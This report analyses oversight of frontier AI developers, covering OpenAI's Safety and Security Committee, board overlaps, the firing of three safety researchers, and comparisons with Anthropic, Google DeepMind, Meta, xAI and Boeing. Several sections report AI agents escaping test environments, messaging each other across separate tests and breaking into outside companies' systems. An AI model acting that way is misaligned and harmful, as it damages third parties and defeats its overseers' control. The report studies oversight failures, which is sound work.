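Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, issued a Statement of No Objection, meaning her office would not oppose the restructuring. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists the commitments OpenAI made in return. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, signed the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), a contract with the nonprofit. A San Francisco court settles any disputes over the contract, which ends only if both sides agree in writing.

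The most unusual term in OpenAI's charter removes the balancing of interests normally required of PBC directors when they decide safety and security issues. On these issues, directors must consider only the mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, and may not consider shareholders' financial interests "or any other interest".

Suppose a three-month delay to a model would cost OpenAI $2 billion in sales. Directors of an ordinary PBC could count the lost sales as a reason to release the model, but OpenAI's directors could not. They could still accept an argument that the money would pay for safety research, or that a less careful rival would take the lead during the delay, because both arguments are about the mission. Anthropic used a version of the second argument when it dropped its commitment to pause. OpenAI's rule stops directors from openly trading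 safety for profit, but it gives little protection if they believe that whatever helps OpenAI also helps humanity.

The rule also applies only to "safety and security issues", and OpenAI has not publicly explained what it counts as one. Not For Private Gain asks, for example, whether the committee had any say over the company's contract with the Pentagon. Kolter told the Associated Press that his job covers "the entire swath of safety and security issues" raised by widely used AI, not just threats to human existence (Fortune (2025)).

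California's memorandum gives the committee several powers:

- It oversees the safety processes for developing and releasing models throughout OpenAI.
- It has "an effective approval right" over the for-profit company's actions on safety and security, under a separate contract between the company and the nonprofit.
- It can require extra safeguards or halt a release, even if the model has passed the company's own risk thresholds.

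The last of these depends most on expertise. A lawyer or an auditor can check whether a model passed the required tests. But to halt a model that passed all of them, a committee member has to believe the tests were inadequate and persuade colleagues, which is hard without knowing how such tests fail.

California and Delaware took considerable care over the committee's authority and independence, but neither required it to have any experts. The chair must be a director of the nonprofit and may not be a director of the company. When Kolter leaves, the Foundation could replace him with a banker or a retired politician who meets that test. The memorandum sets no qualifications for the other members, so the committee's expertise depends on whom the Foundation's directors choose.

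### Two boards with nearly the same members

The Foundation has 11 directors, and nine of them also sit on the company's board. The nine are D'Angelo, Nakasone, Seligman, Altman, Taylor, Sue Desmond-Hellmann, the investor Adebayo Ogunlesi, and two bank chief executives, David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY. Dina (2026) reported in *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* that Vélez and Vince joined both boards in July 2026. Kolter and Christiano sit only on the Foundation's board.

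This overlap weakens the Foundation's main power. Dismissing the company's directors would take six votes on the Foundation's 11-member board. Kolter and Christiano would need four of the other nine members to join them, and all nine also sit on the company's board. On the committee, with the five members in the table, they would need only one more vote to halt a release.

The nine could also change the committee. The nonprofit's board gave it its authority in September 2024. The memorandum protects the power to halt releases, and the Foundation must warn California before it makes material changes to the committee's authority, but not before it replaces ordinary members. A board that found the committee too strict could therefore appoint more lenient members without changing its powers.

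*Not For Private Gain* adds that six of the ten directors in office before Christiano's appointment had commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. Quora and the two banks, for example, are large customers. The *OpenAI Report Card*, which campaigners published in October 2026, says D'Angelo also had a personal stake in the chipmaker Cerebras when OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with it. None of this shows that a director put money ahead of safety. But D'Angelo could cast the deciding vote if the committee split, and a long delay to OpenAI's models could reduce demand for chips.

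There is a reasonable case for some overlap between the two boards. The directors who removed Altman in 2023 failed partly because they knew too little about what was happening inside the company. People who sit on both boards see the company's accounts, plans and problems as they arise, and OpenAI must train them every year on their duties to each board. Kolter gets much of the same benefit without a seat on the company's board, since he may attend every meeting of that board and its committees and must receive the information its directors receive. But if executives keep a safety problem from those directors, nothing in the agreement would bring it to Kolter.

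California's memorandum also gave OpenAI a year to find a second director who would serve only on the nonprofit's board. Christiano's appointment on September 9, 2026 met that requirement about six weeks early. The *OpenAI Report Card* calls this the bare minimum, which is correct about the number of directors. But OpenAI could have met the requirement with almost anyone, and it made the bolder choice of someone who said publicly that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. Сизов (2026) reports in *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* that Christiano joined because he thought OpenAI could lower that risk considerably if it acted well.

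The committee's members all work part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation employs anyone to help them oversee the company. The Foundation made its first full-time hires in March 2026, mostly to run its grants, and had no chief executive six months later. At the *Musk v. Altman* trial, Taylor said the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization".

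The Safety and Security Committee can halt any release, and the Foundation can get staff and resources for it from the company. Under the memorandum, the company must supply what the Foundation reasonably needs, free of charge. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. The Foundation could, for example, ask for 20 engineers to run the committee's own tests. It is unknown whether it has ever asked for any.

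### The releases the committee delayed

Before 2026, critics could fairly argue that the nonprofit's control was only formal. Robert Weissman of the campaign group Public Citizen called it "illusory" when the restructuring went through, because he saw no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business (The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025)).

Kolter's testimony in May 2026 is the best evidence against that view. He said the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay of models", and that many other times its requests for more information or data before its final review had delayed releases. He said the company had not pushed back when the committee used its authority. He was under oath, but he had an interest in showing that his committee worked.

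The delays caused by the committee's requests for data may be stronger evidence that it does more than listen to presentations. It apparently found gaps often enough to affect the schedule, as one would hope with a chair who studies how to test models.

It is harder to judge how much the delays achieved. A company will readily accept a delay of three days, so the lack of resistance could mean that OpenAI respects the committee or that the committee has never asked for a major concession. Kolter does not date the formal requests in the published extracts, so one or both could have come before the 2025 restructuring. OpenAI could settle much of this by publishing the name of each delayed model, the length of the delay and what changed during it.

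Little is public about the committee's decisions on particular models. It reviewed o1-preview in 2024 and evidently let the release go ahead. Astra, which OpenAI judged to have reached its "Critical" level for cybersecurity, came out in early September 2026. According to Сизов, the committee has the final say on such releases, so it presumably approved Astra or at least chose not to stop it. OpenAI had paused some of Astra's training and testing in August while it strengthened security, but it has not attributed the pause to the committee.

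Astra was also a difficult case for the committee because OpenAI's safety framework, which dated from April 2025, listed no safeguards for models at the Critical level. The company had promised to add them before any model reached that level, but had still not added them when Not For Private Gain published its review in September. The members therefore had no published standard for judging whether Astra's safeguards were good enough, and could rely only on their own expertise and what the company told them.

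### The Hugging Face break-in

The committee's power to halt releases did not prevent the company's most serious known safety failure, which involved models OpenAI was still training and testing. In July 2026, around 700 of OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They stole credentials and copied private code, and OpenAI took about a week to realise that its models were responsible.

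OpenAI had earlier warnings. In May, its staff noticed that agents in separate tests were leaving each other messages. On June 27, they traced suspicious activity to a cybersecurity evaluation but advised that stopping it "was not required". Agents crashed an internal server on July 4, and the company resumed the tests three days later.

The committee oversees how OpenAI both develops and releases models, so these decisions fell within its remit. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone told the committee about the warnings. Its expertise was of no use if nobody did, but if somebody did, the members may have made the same misjudgment as the staff. OpenAI has said that the committee is overseeing the investigation, but by early September Kolter had not commented publicly on the incident.

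Release reviews come at a predictable time, and the company has to prepare evidence for them. Accidents during testing are unpredictable, and part-time directors will usually hear of one only if an employee decides that it matters. Kolter or Christiano might well have understood what it meant for isolated agents to start exchanging messages. A rule requiring the company to report every escape from a test environment to the committee within a day would have given them the chance to assess it.

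### The dismissal of three safety researchers

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who all worked on safety. Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in. Korbak was the main technical contact for METR, the nonprofit that OpenAI had brought in to examine it independently.

OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports that the company denied dismissing them over safety concerns or for speaking out, and said its work requires a high degree of trust. OpenAI told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct with several violations (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026). It did not connect the dismissals to METR or the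 break-in, and it has not published the details.

The researchers give a different explanation for each case:

- Korbak says OpenAI told him in person, and never in writing, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. He replies that talking to METR was his job.
- Wang says the reason she heard was that she had opened an executive's email. By her account, the company had given her access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked. She clicked on a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes.
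- Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems' reasoning open to monitoring. He says he removed sensitive details before sharing documents and kept his managers informed. He believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

They gave this account in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the Safety and Security Committee and others. They denied leaking information about Astra to the press. They also mentioned a rumour that they had shared a board-level memo, and said nobody at the company had raised it with them. They asked OpenAI to keep its promise to give outside auditors a place inside the company, and to write clear rules on what staff may tell the auditors.

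Both accounts could be partly true. Korbak may have told METR more than a policy allowed while believing his job required it, particularly if OpenAI was writing its rules for the investigation as it went along, as alleged in the letter. In that case, the dispute would be about whether a mistake under unclear rules deserved dismissal. But if the three repeatedly ignored clear instructions, as OpenAI maintains, any company guarding dangerous technology would have grounds to act. Outsiders cannot tell which account is closer to the truth without seeing the policies and messages.

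The committee could ask to see both. It oversees OpenAI's safety practices, which surely include how staff share evidence with outside evaluators. Neither side has described the committee playing any part in the dismissals, and the committee has not published a response to the letter. According to the letter, Balesni's work involved discussions with board members, so at least some directors knew of it.

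The committee also has its own interest in the outcome. In 2023, the directors' information about Altman came largely from senior staff who were willing to talk to them. If safety researchers now conclude that they could lose their jobs for sharing evidence, Kolter and his colleagues will depend even more on what executives choose to present. A public statement that any employee may bring safety evidence directly to the committee would place little burden on OpenAI and would reduce that danger, whoever is right about the dismissals.

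### State attorneys general and private enforcers

The OpenAI Foundation answers to public officials, while the private parties who can hold Anthropic's LTBT to its duties are mostly insiders and large shareholders.

| | OpenAI Foundation | Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust |
|---|---|---|
| Who can go to court | The attorneys general of California and Delaware | The trustees, the company, the founders' company and shareholders with at least 10% of the votes |
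| On whose behalf | The public | Mostly their own, though trustees could act for the public |
| What they know | What OpenAI reports at regular meetings and in advance notices | A great deal if they work at the company, less if they are shareholders |
| Reason to hold back | Many other duties, and the state's interest in keeping OpenAI's jobs | They might have to sue colleagues or demand decisions that cost them money |

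Delaware's Department of Justice says its attorney general represents the nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity". Nobody has a comparable role at Anthropic. The attorneys general have also shown that they can influence OpenAI, which abandoned its original plan after they objected.

They had unusually strong leverage at that point, however, because OpenAI wanted to complete its restructuring and an objection could have tied it up in court. Since then the states have had to rely on supervision. The Foundation's directors must be available to meet California's officials twice a year, and the company's senior staff must be available every quarter. OpenAI must also give 21 days' notice before the Foundation agrees to a change of control, a new mission or a weakening of the Class N stock. During that period California may hire experts at the Foundation's expense and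 could go to court, but it has no veto.

The notice requirements do not cover ordinary releases, so an attorney general could learn at a quarterly meeting that OpenAI had released a dangerous model two months earlier. A lawsuit over whether directors had considered only the mission would also be difficult, because directors rarely record that they chose profit over safety. The memorandum is easier to enforce where a breach would be obvious, for example if OpenAI abolished the committee or put its chair on the company's board.

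The attorneys general also have some stake in OpenAI's success. California's memorandum opens with several clauses about the jobs and tax revenue the company brings to the state, and its first term keeps the headquarters there. That does not mean Bonta would overlook a serious breach, but a regulator who has negotiated to keep a company in the state may hesitate to drive it away.

The Hugging Face break-in is the first serious test of this arrangement. According to the *OpenAI Report Card*, California's attorney general is investigating the break-in. A finding that OpenAI ignored its commitments would show that a state can enforce safety promises after negotiations end.

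### Amoral drift and the campaign against the restructuring

In 2025 the Harvard Law Review used the term "amoral drift" for the tendency of structures like OpenAI's to shift gradually toward profit. This can happen even if nobody abandons the mission. A company needs money, investors want fewer limits on their returns, and the company's leaders conclude that the mission will fail unless they agree. They can use the same reasoning the next time the company needs money.

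OpenAI's history fits this description closely. In 2025 the company removed the cap it had placed on investors' returns in 2019. Its finance chief told staff in August 2026 that it would be a public company in 2027 or sooner. In 2023 the board's six members included an AI researcher and a specialist in AI policy. The two directors it added in July 2026 run banks.

Opponents of the restructuring tried to stop this process in April 2025, when a group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations petitioned California's attorney general to protect OpenAI's charitable assets. OpenAI replied in its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) that the petition "advances serious misconceptions" about its charitable focus and its commitment to its founding principles. CalMatters asked OpenAI what safeguards would keep the Foundation independent and received no answer.

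The nonprofit's legal mission did not change in the restructuring, and Delaware's Department of Justice describes it as including the safe development of the technology. This weakens the campaigners' later complaint, in the *OpenAI Report Card*, that OpenAI dropped explicit references to safety from its mission statement. Their later criticisms of the overlapping boards and the committee's apparent lack of staff are stronger, because both make it harder for the Foundation to use powers it undoubtedly has.

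The drift toward profit has sometimes reversed. The December 2024 plan would have left the nonprofit with no role in safety, but the final plan gave its committee a contractual right of approval and a charter that puts the mission first. Altman sat on the committee in May 2024, and two of the field's specialists sit on it now. In each case, people outside management had applied pressure or were about to. Two attorneys general pushed for the change in the plan, and Christiano's appointment came after the Hugging Face break-in and shortly before a deadline. This suggests that the slide toward profit is strong, but that outsiders can interrupt it if they have some leverage and keep using it.

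A stock market listing would be the next occasion to revisit the Foundation's rights. The company needs the Foundation's written approval to weaken the Class N stock or to create most kinds of new stock with a vote on directors, so new investors could not simply buy control. The Foundation's board would decide whether to give that approval, and nine of its 11 members also run the company that wants to list. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that the committee's contractual rights will also survive the offering, because the contract is not public. California would have 21 days to respond to any proposal to reduce the Foundation's rights, and OpenAI would need the cooperation of investors and regulators, as it did in 2025.

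## Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI: safety decisions under a parent company or founder

Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, Google's parent company, and xAI has belonged to the rocket company SpaceX since February 2026. Founders hold most of the shareholder votes at Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX, so one or two people at each can choose the whole board. No trust or nonprofit appoints directors at any of the three. At Anthropic, by contrast, the founders' majority elects only three of the seven directors.

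### DeepMind's attempt to become independent

DeepMind's founders wanted something like Anthropic's trust years before Anthropic existed. When Google bought London-based DeepMind in 2014, they negotiated a contract called the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement. According to 9to5Google, it prevented Google from unilaterally taking control of DeepMind's technology and gave an ethics board sole control of any artificial general intelligence (AGI) that DeepMind created. Formally, the board had more power than Anthropic's trustees, who mostly choose directors. But it could use that power only once somebody decided that a system counted as AGI, and outsiders did not know who its members were.

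DeepMind also had trouble finding outside overseers it could trust. Few outsiders at the time cared enough about advanced AI to oversee it, and some of those who did wanted to build it themselves. *Book review*, a post about the DeepMind history *The Infinity Machine*, recounts that Elon Musk and Reid Hoffman attended a DeepMind safety board meeting at SpaceX, where they heard DeepMind's plans. Both then backed OpenAI, a new rival, and DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, was angry at how they had used what they heard.

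DeepMind's managers spent years asking Google for an independent legal structure. Singh (2021) reports in *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* that their proposals included a partial spinout and a legal form used by nonprofit groups. Google ended the talks in April 2021, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Slashdot's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent*. An ethics board staffed mostly with Google executives would review DeepMind's work instead.

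Google had reason to refuse because it was paying for the research, and DeepMind had lost £477 million in 2019. The managers had little bargaining power because Google already owned the company. Anthropic's founders planned their trust early, when investors who disliked it could decline to invest. DeepMind's experience suggests that founders who want independent oversight should secure it before they sell control.

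### Who approves a Gemini release

In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory, and the combined unit now builds the Gemini models. Its Launch Review forum approves model releases, according to Google's *Progress Report* (2026). A separate AGI Futures Council, made up of senior Google managers and Alphabet directors, advises on long-term risks and opportunities but does not approve releases.

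Google's rules are vague about who can stop a release. Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model that reaches one of the listed danger thresholds can go to outside users only after "the appropriate governance function" accepts the remaining risk. The framework does not identify that function. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a post by a researcher at GovAI, criticises the framework for not explaining who can block a deployment or what happens when internal teams disagree.

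The framework also lets Google conclude that releasing a model would add little risk if other companies already offer similarly capable models with few safeguards. Anthropic's board and trust must both approve some risk reports that rely heavily on this argument, but Google can accept it without approval from anyone independent of the company. This is probably the clearest difference that a trust makes to the formal rules for releasing a model.

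In 2025 Alphabet's board included the computer scientist John Hennessy, its chair, and Frances Arnold, a Nobel laureate in chemistry. Neither specialises in AI safety, but Hennessy knows far more about computing than most of the directors Anthropic's trust has elected. His knowledge may not matter much if decisions about Gemini rarely reach the board.

In August 2026 Hassabis gave up daily control of Google DeepMind to become its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist. Koray Kavukcuoglu, who started DeepMind's deep learning team, now runs the unit and reports to Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive. In the memos published as *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, Pichai and Hassabis describe the chair's role as strategic and advisory. Several engineers told Nolan that they feared losing the "firewall" between DeepMind and its parent (*Google's DeepMind is having an identity crisis*, 2026).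 Google disputes this and says DeepMind keeps its research autonomy.

Nolan also reports that Gemini 3.5 Pro had missed three release dates by then. Google may have been fixing a safety problem, or the model may not have been good enough to sell. An unexplained delay is poor evidence of caution at any company.

### Meta's founder and directors

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder, is also its chairman and chief executive. In 2025 he held about 13% of the company's stock but about 61% of the votes, because most of his shares carry ten votes each. A director who tried to block a release that Zuckerberg wanted could lose their seat at the next annual election.

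Meta's board in 2025 had plenty of experience in technology businesses. Its members included Hock Tan, who runs the chipmaker Broadcom, Patrick Collison, a co-founder of the payments company Stripe, and the investor Marc Andreessen. None was an AI safety specialist. In a 2023 essay, Andreessen had dismissed the idea that AI might decide to kill humanity as a "category error". He knows the industry well, so his example shows that knowledge of AI does not guarantee concern about its dangers.

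In 2024 Meta also set up a group of four outside advisers on AI and technology, all entrepreneurs or investors. Within about a year, two of them, Collison and Charlie Songhurst, had joined the board, and a third, Nat Friedman, had become a Meta executive. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar similarly moved from Anthropic's trust to the company, but Meta's advisers, unlike the trust, never had any power over the company's board.

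After a privacy scandal, Meta accepted a 2019 US Federal Trade Commission requirement to create an independent privacy committee on its board, whose members Zuckerberg could not dismiss on his own. A regulator could ask for a similar committee on AI safety, with members who understand model testing, while leaving Zuckerberg in control of the company.

### How xAI lost its benefit status

Musk founded xAI in Nevada in 2023 as a benefit corporation, that state's equivalent of a PBC. By May 2024 the company had dropped that status without announcing it. Musk was suing OpenAI at the time, accusing it of putting profit ahead of its mission.

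After xAI dropped its public benefit status, its directors no longer had to weigh a public benefit against profit. This probably changed little in practice, because the commitment had been easy for Musk to drop. He controlled xAI before and after the change, and no outside body had ever had the right to choose its directors.

xAI merged with X, Musk's social network, in March 2025, and SpaceX bought the combined company less than a year later. SpaceX's directors now oversee rockets, satellites, a social network and AI models, so they have less time for AI than the directors of a separate AI company would. The purchase also gave xAI a richer parent that could cover its losses. That might ease the pressure to release models early, or let xAI keep taking risks that its own investors would have questioned.

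SpaceX could also have improved xAI's oversight, since SpaceX engineers regularly decide how much risk is acceptable before crewed launches. But the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which covers evidence up to June 3, found no sign of a meaningful safety team at xAI. xAI also had no procedure connecting dangerous test results to release decisions.

### Three companies and one testing contractor

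In 2026, Anthropic, Meta and Google all disclosed that their models had broken into outside systems during cybersecurity tests run by the same contractor, Irregular. In each case, a mistake in the test setup had given the models internet access. The similar causes make it easier to compare how the companies responded.

| | Anthropic | Meta | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who elects most directors | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Zuckerberg | Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin |
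| Outside systems entered | Three organisations, in the first disclosure | One third-party service | Three companies |
| How the public learned | Anthropic announced it on July 30 | Meta confirmed it in early August | Google confirmed it in September, after a newspaper report |
| Response | Searched its past tests and told those affected | Began an investigation and promised a report | Confirmed the newspaper's account |
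| Visible role for the board or trust | None | None | None |

Anthropic was the most open about its incidents. Chan (2026) reports in *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* that the company found them by reviewing more than 141,000 test runs. It notified Irregular and the affected organisations on a Monday and published its findings that Thursday, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). In September it disclosed a fourth incident and published an assessment that described its models' behaviour as reckless.

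Meta's first statement was much shorter. A spokesperson confirmed the break-in, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Meta says AI model hacked into another company's systems during cybersecurity testing* (2026). Meta said its model had exploited a security flaw after a "misconfiguration" gave it internet access, according to Ortutay's *Meta says its AI model hacked another company* (2026).

Gemini's break-ins happened in May, about four months before Google confirmed them. Sabin (2026) notes in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* that by September Google was one of the only AI labs that had not disclosed a security lapse. In *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests* (2026), TechSpot accuses Google of keeping quiet for months. That criticism is fair if Google knew early on, but it is not clear when the company found out. Kerns (2026) reports in *Gemini hacked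 multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* that Gemini took no information from the systems it entered, so Google may have considered the matter minor.

Anthropic, the company with a trust, therefore disclosed the most and was the first of the three to do so. This is some evidence that trust control encourages disclosure, but there are other good explanations. OpenAI had disclosed its own break-in at Hugging Face about a week earlier, which gave every developer a reason to check its own tests. Anthropic markets itself on safety and was preparing to sell shares, so it had more to lose than Google if a newspaper found the incidents first. Its trustees may have pressed for openness, but neither they nor the company has said so.

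The incidents also show that expertise does not always prevent accidents. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that specialises in testing advanced models, found that agents in its own tests had acted against real people and organisations. It had deliberately given them internet access and switched off some safeguards. According to Ortutay, the institute contained the problem within about an hour of discovering it and then announced it.

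### Models withheld and released

Companies without a trust sometimes hold models back too. In June 2023 Meta announced Voicebox, which could imitate a person's voice from a two-second recording. It published the research but kept the model and its code private because of the risk of misuse. This did Meta little commercial harm, because Voicebox was a research project and no Meta product depended on it. A month later, Meta let almost anyone download Llama 2, a language model that mattered much more to its business.

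xAI's release of Grok 4 in July 2025 went the other way. The company published no safety report with the model, and safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly criticised it. Days earlier, Grok had posted antisemitic messages on X. xAI published a description of its safety tests about six weeks after the release, too late to influence the decision. Six months later, people used Grok to make sexualised images of women and children, and xAI restricted the feature only after regulators in several countries objected.

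Safety reports have been late or missing at companies both with and without a controlling founder or parent. Google published its first safety documentation for Gemini 2.5 Pro about three weeks after making the model available in March 2025. OpenAI, which was controlled by a nonprofit, released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a safety report, on the grounds that it was not a frontier model.

Ownership made even less difference to the companies' promises to pause. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to stop on their own if their models became too dangerous, and some cited competition. Because all four did this, competition seems to have influenced the decision more than who appoints the directors.

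### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce the risks of advanced AI, publishes the best-known comparison of AI developers' safety practices. For the July 2026 edition, seven outside experts graded nine companies in six areas, using evidence on 37 indicators. Each expert chose how much weight to give the indicators, and the institute averaged their grades on a scale from 0 (F) to 4.0 (A).

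| Company | Who controls the board | Overall grade | Score | Governance and accountability | Safety framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A trust elects the majority | C+ | 2.66 | B | B- |
| OpenAI | A nonprofit | C | 2.28 | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | Alphabet, which its founders control | C | 2.01 | C- | C |
| Meta | Its founder | D+ | 1.32 | D+ | C- |
| xAI | SpaceX, which its founder controls | F | 0.65 | F | D |

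The other four were Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, which each received a D-, and DeepSeek and Mistral, which failed.

The two companies with a trust or nonprofit came first and second in this table, which appears to support those structures. But scores differed much more among the companies without one than between the best of them, Google DeepMind, and OpenAI. Google DeepMind was only 0.27 points behind OpenAI, while it was 1.36 points ahead of xAI.

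In the 2025 editions, a company could earn a better grade for having a trust, whether or not the trust had ever changed a decision, because company structure and mandate was one of the governance indicators. Most of the others concerned whistleblower protection. As a rough check, averaging the published letter grades for the five areas other than governance gives Anthropic about 2.5, OpenAI 2.1 and Google DeepMind 2.0. Anthropic keeps its lead, but OpenAI's lead over Google DeepMind nearly disappears.

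A company's openness also affects its results. The experts relied largely on public material and used a company survey to fill the gaps. Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not answer the survey, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The five companies that did answer took the top five places. Careful companies may be more willing to answer questions, but experts may also give low grades when they have no information. The scores do not certify how safely any particular model performs, according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index*.

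The index is still useful for finding specific weaknesses that would not be obvious from a company's ownership structure. It recommends that OpenAI stop executives from overriding the company's internal safety advisers. It credits Meta with a reasonable whistleblowing policy on paper, but finds that the company undermined the policy by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement.

### Separating the structure from the founders

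Even a perfect index could not show how a trust affects safety decisions, because companies do not adopt trusts at random. Anthropic's founders designed its trust because they already worried about AI. If Anthropic is more careful than Meta, the trust may be the reason, or its founders might have made similar decisions without one. Nine companies are too few to separate these explanations statistically.

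Comparing Anthropic with Google DeepMind is a rough way around this problem, because DeepMind's founders also worried about advanced AI and sought independent oversight but did not get it. If a trust mattered a lot, Google DeepMind should do much worse than Anthropic. It scores 0.65 points lower, a noticeable gap but only about half the one between Anthropic and Meta. This tentatively suggests that founders' concern explains a good part of Anthropic's lead over Meta. But Google DeepMind also differs from Anthropic in size, wealth and the number of products that depend on its models, and any of these could affect its grade.

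xAI is a warning against judging founders' concern by their public statements. Musk had warned about AI for years, and in 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. He also founded xAI as a benefit corporation. It nevertheless has one of the lowest scores in the index. A founder may sincerely fear AI in general while trusting himself to build it, and a body that can overrule him is most useful in exactly that situation.

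The change of leadership at Google DeepMind could provide better evidence than any comparison between companies. Hassabis has handed over daily control, while Alphabet's ownership and the rules for approving releases have stayed the same. If Google starts releasing models with less testing, or publishes less about their risks, that would suggest its earlier caution depended on him, although growing competition could also explain the change. Anthropic's trust could face a similar test when the company's founders leave.

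## Expert directors in aviation and banking

Few AI developers have safety experts on their boards, but aviation, accounting and banking have used expert directors long enough to have a track record. Boeing is the closest parallel to an AI company that adds such experts. Its board barely oversaw safety when two 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Boeing then recruited directors who knew aviation, and in January 2024 it had another serious failure.

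### How Boeing's board handled the 737 MAX

Boeing's shareholders sued its directors over the billions of dollars the crashes had cost the company. Judge Zurn (2021) let their main claim proceed in *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation*. A court has to accept shareholders' allegations as true at that stage, and the two sides settled before trial, so nobody fully tested the allegations. However, the shareholders had obtained more than 44,000 internal Boeing documents.

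None of the five committees on Boeing's board was responsible for aircraft safety. The audit committee dealt with risk in general but concentrated on finance and production. Boeing's engineers had an internal panel for safety concerns, but it had no link to the board, and no employee complaints about the 737 MAX reached the directors.

Many of those directors were political insiders or financial executives. In August 2011 the board approved the 737 MAX, an older model with larger engines, to compete with a new Airbus. According to three people at the meeting, directors asked about schedules and customer contracts, but none asked how the larger engines would affect safety. They then left the rest of the programme to the chief executive.

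The new engines tended to tilt the aircraft's nose up. Boeing added software called MCAS to push it back down, and let a single sensor trigger it. Boeing found that a malfunction could be catastrophic if pilots took more than ten seconds to respond, but assumed they would respond within four. An aerospace engineer on the board would probably have objected to the single sensor, because a basic rule of the profession is that one faulty part should not bring down the whole system. But the board's papers did not mention the single sensor, so even an engineer would have had to think to ask where the software got its data.

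The first crash, in Indonesia on October 29, 2018, killed 189 people. US regulators soon estimated that the 737 MAX would have a fatal crash every two to three years unless Boeing corrected the software, and Boeing's own analysis supported the estimate. Management told the directors that the aircraft was safe. The chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, first wrote to them about the crash a week after it happened, and their first call about it, on November 23, was optional. In February 2019 the directors decided to delay any investigation of their own. Two weeks later the second crash, in Ethiopia, killed 157 people.

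Muilenburg was an engineer by training, but technical knowledge at the top of the company did not keep the board informed. Arthur Collins, the director who pressed hardest for change, drew on experience outside aviation. After the second crash, he proposed giving almost an entire board meeting to quality and safety. He recalled that Medtronic, a medical device company where he had been a director, began every board meeting with product safety before discussing money, a practice that directors could adopt without understanding aircraft.

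### What the duty of oversight requires

The claim against Boeing's directors rested on the duty of oversight, which Delaware's courts set out in the 1996 case *Caremark*. Directors can breach it by making no real attempt to set up a reporting system, or by consciously ignoring its warnings. Shareholders must also show that the directors knew they were failing in their duty, and few such claims succeed.

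Delaware's Supreme Court made the duty somewhat more demanding in *Marchand v. Barnhill* (Strine, 2019). Blue Bell, an ice cream maker, had sold products contaminated with listeria, and three people died. Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors’ Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019) explains that the court reinstated the shareholders' claims because the directors had allegedly not set up reasonable monitoring of a "mission critical" risk. Blue Bell's board had no committee on food safety, no regular time to discuss it and no rule requiring managers to report on it. Zurn found much the same gaps at Boeing.

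None of those gaps concerned the directors' qualifications. *Marchand* requires directors to try to find out about danger, but it does not make them competent to judge what they are told. A board of bankers and politicians could meet this duty by creating a safety committee, requiring regular reports and responding to them in good faith. Even a board of aerospace engineers would fail to meet it if they never discussed safety.

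### The settlement and the new directors

Boeing's settlement went further than the law by requiring expertise. The directors' insurers paid the company $237.5 million, according to FPPA's *Statements on Proposed Settlement of Boeing Lawsuit* (2021). Bloomberg Law's *Boeing Directors Agree to $237.5 Million 737 Max Settlement* reports that Boeing had a year to add a director with a background in aerospace or safety oversight. It also had to keep at least three directors with "knowledge, experience and/or expertise" in aviation, engineering or product-safety oversight, according to *The Boeing Company Shareholder Derivative Litigation*, a page by the shareholders' lawyers, Lieff Cabraser. The settlement also separated the jobs of chairman and chief executive, required regular reports from the company's chief safety officer and created an ombudsman for employees who raised safety concerns.

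The definition of an expert was broad. Boeing met the requirement for an additional director in June 2022 by adding David Gitlin to its board (FlightGlobal). Gitlin ran Carrier, a maker of air conditioners, and had spent more than 20 years in aerospace, including as president of a large parts manufacturer (Boeing, 2022). He knew the industry, but as an executive rather than a safety specialist.

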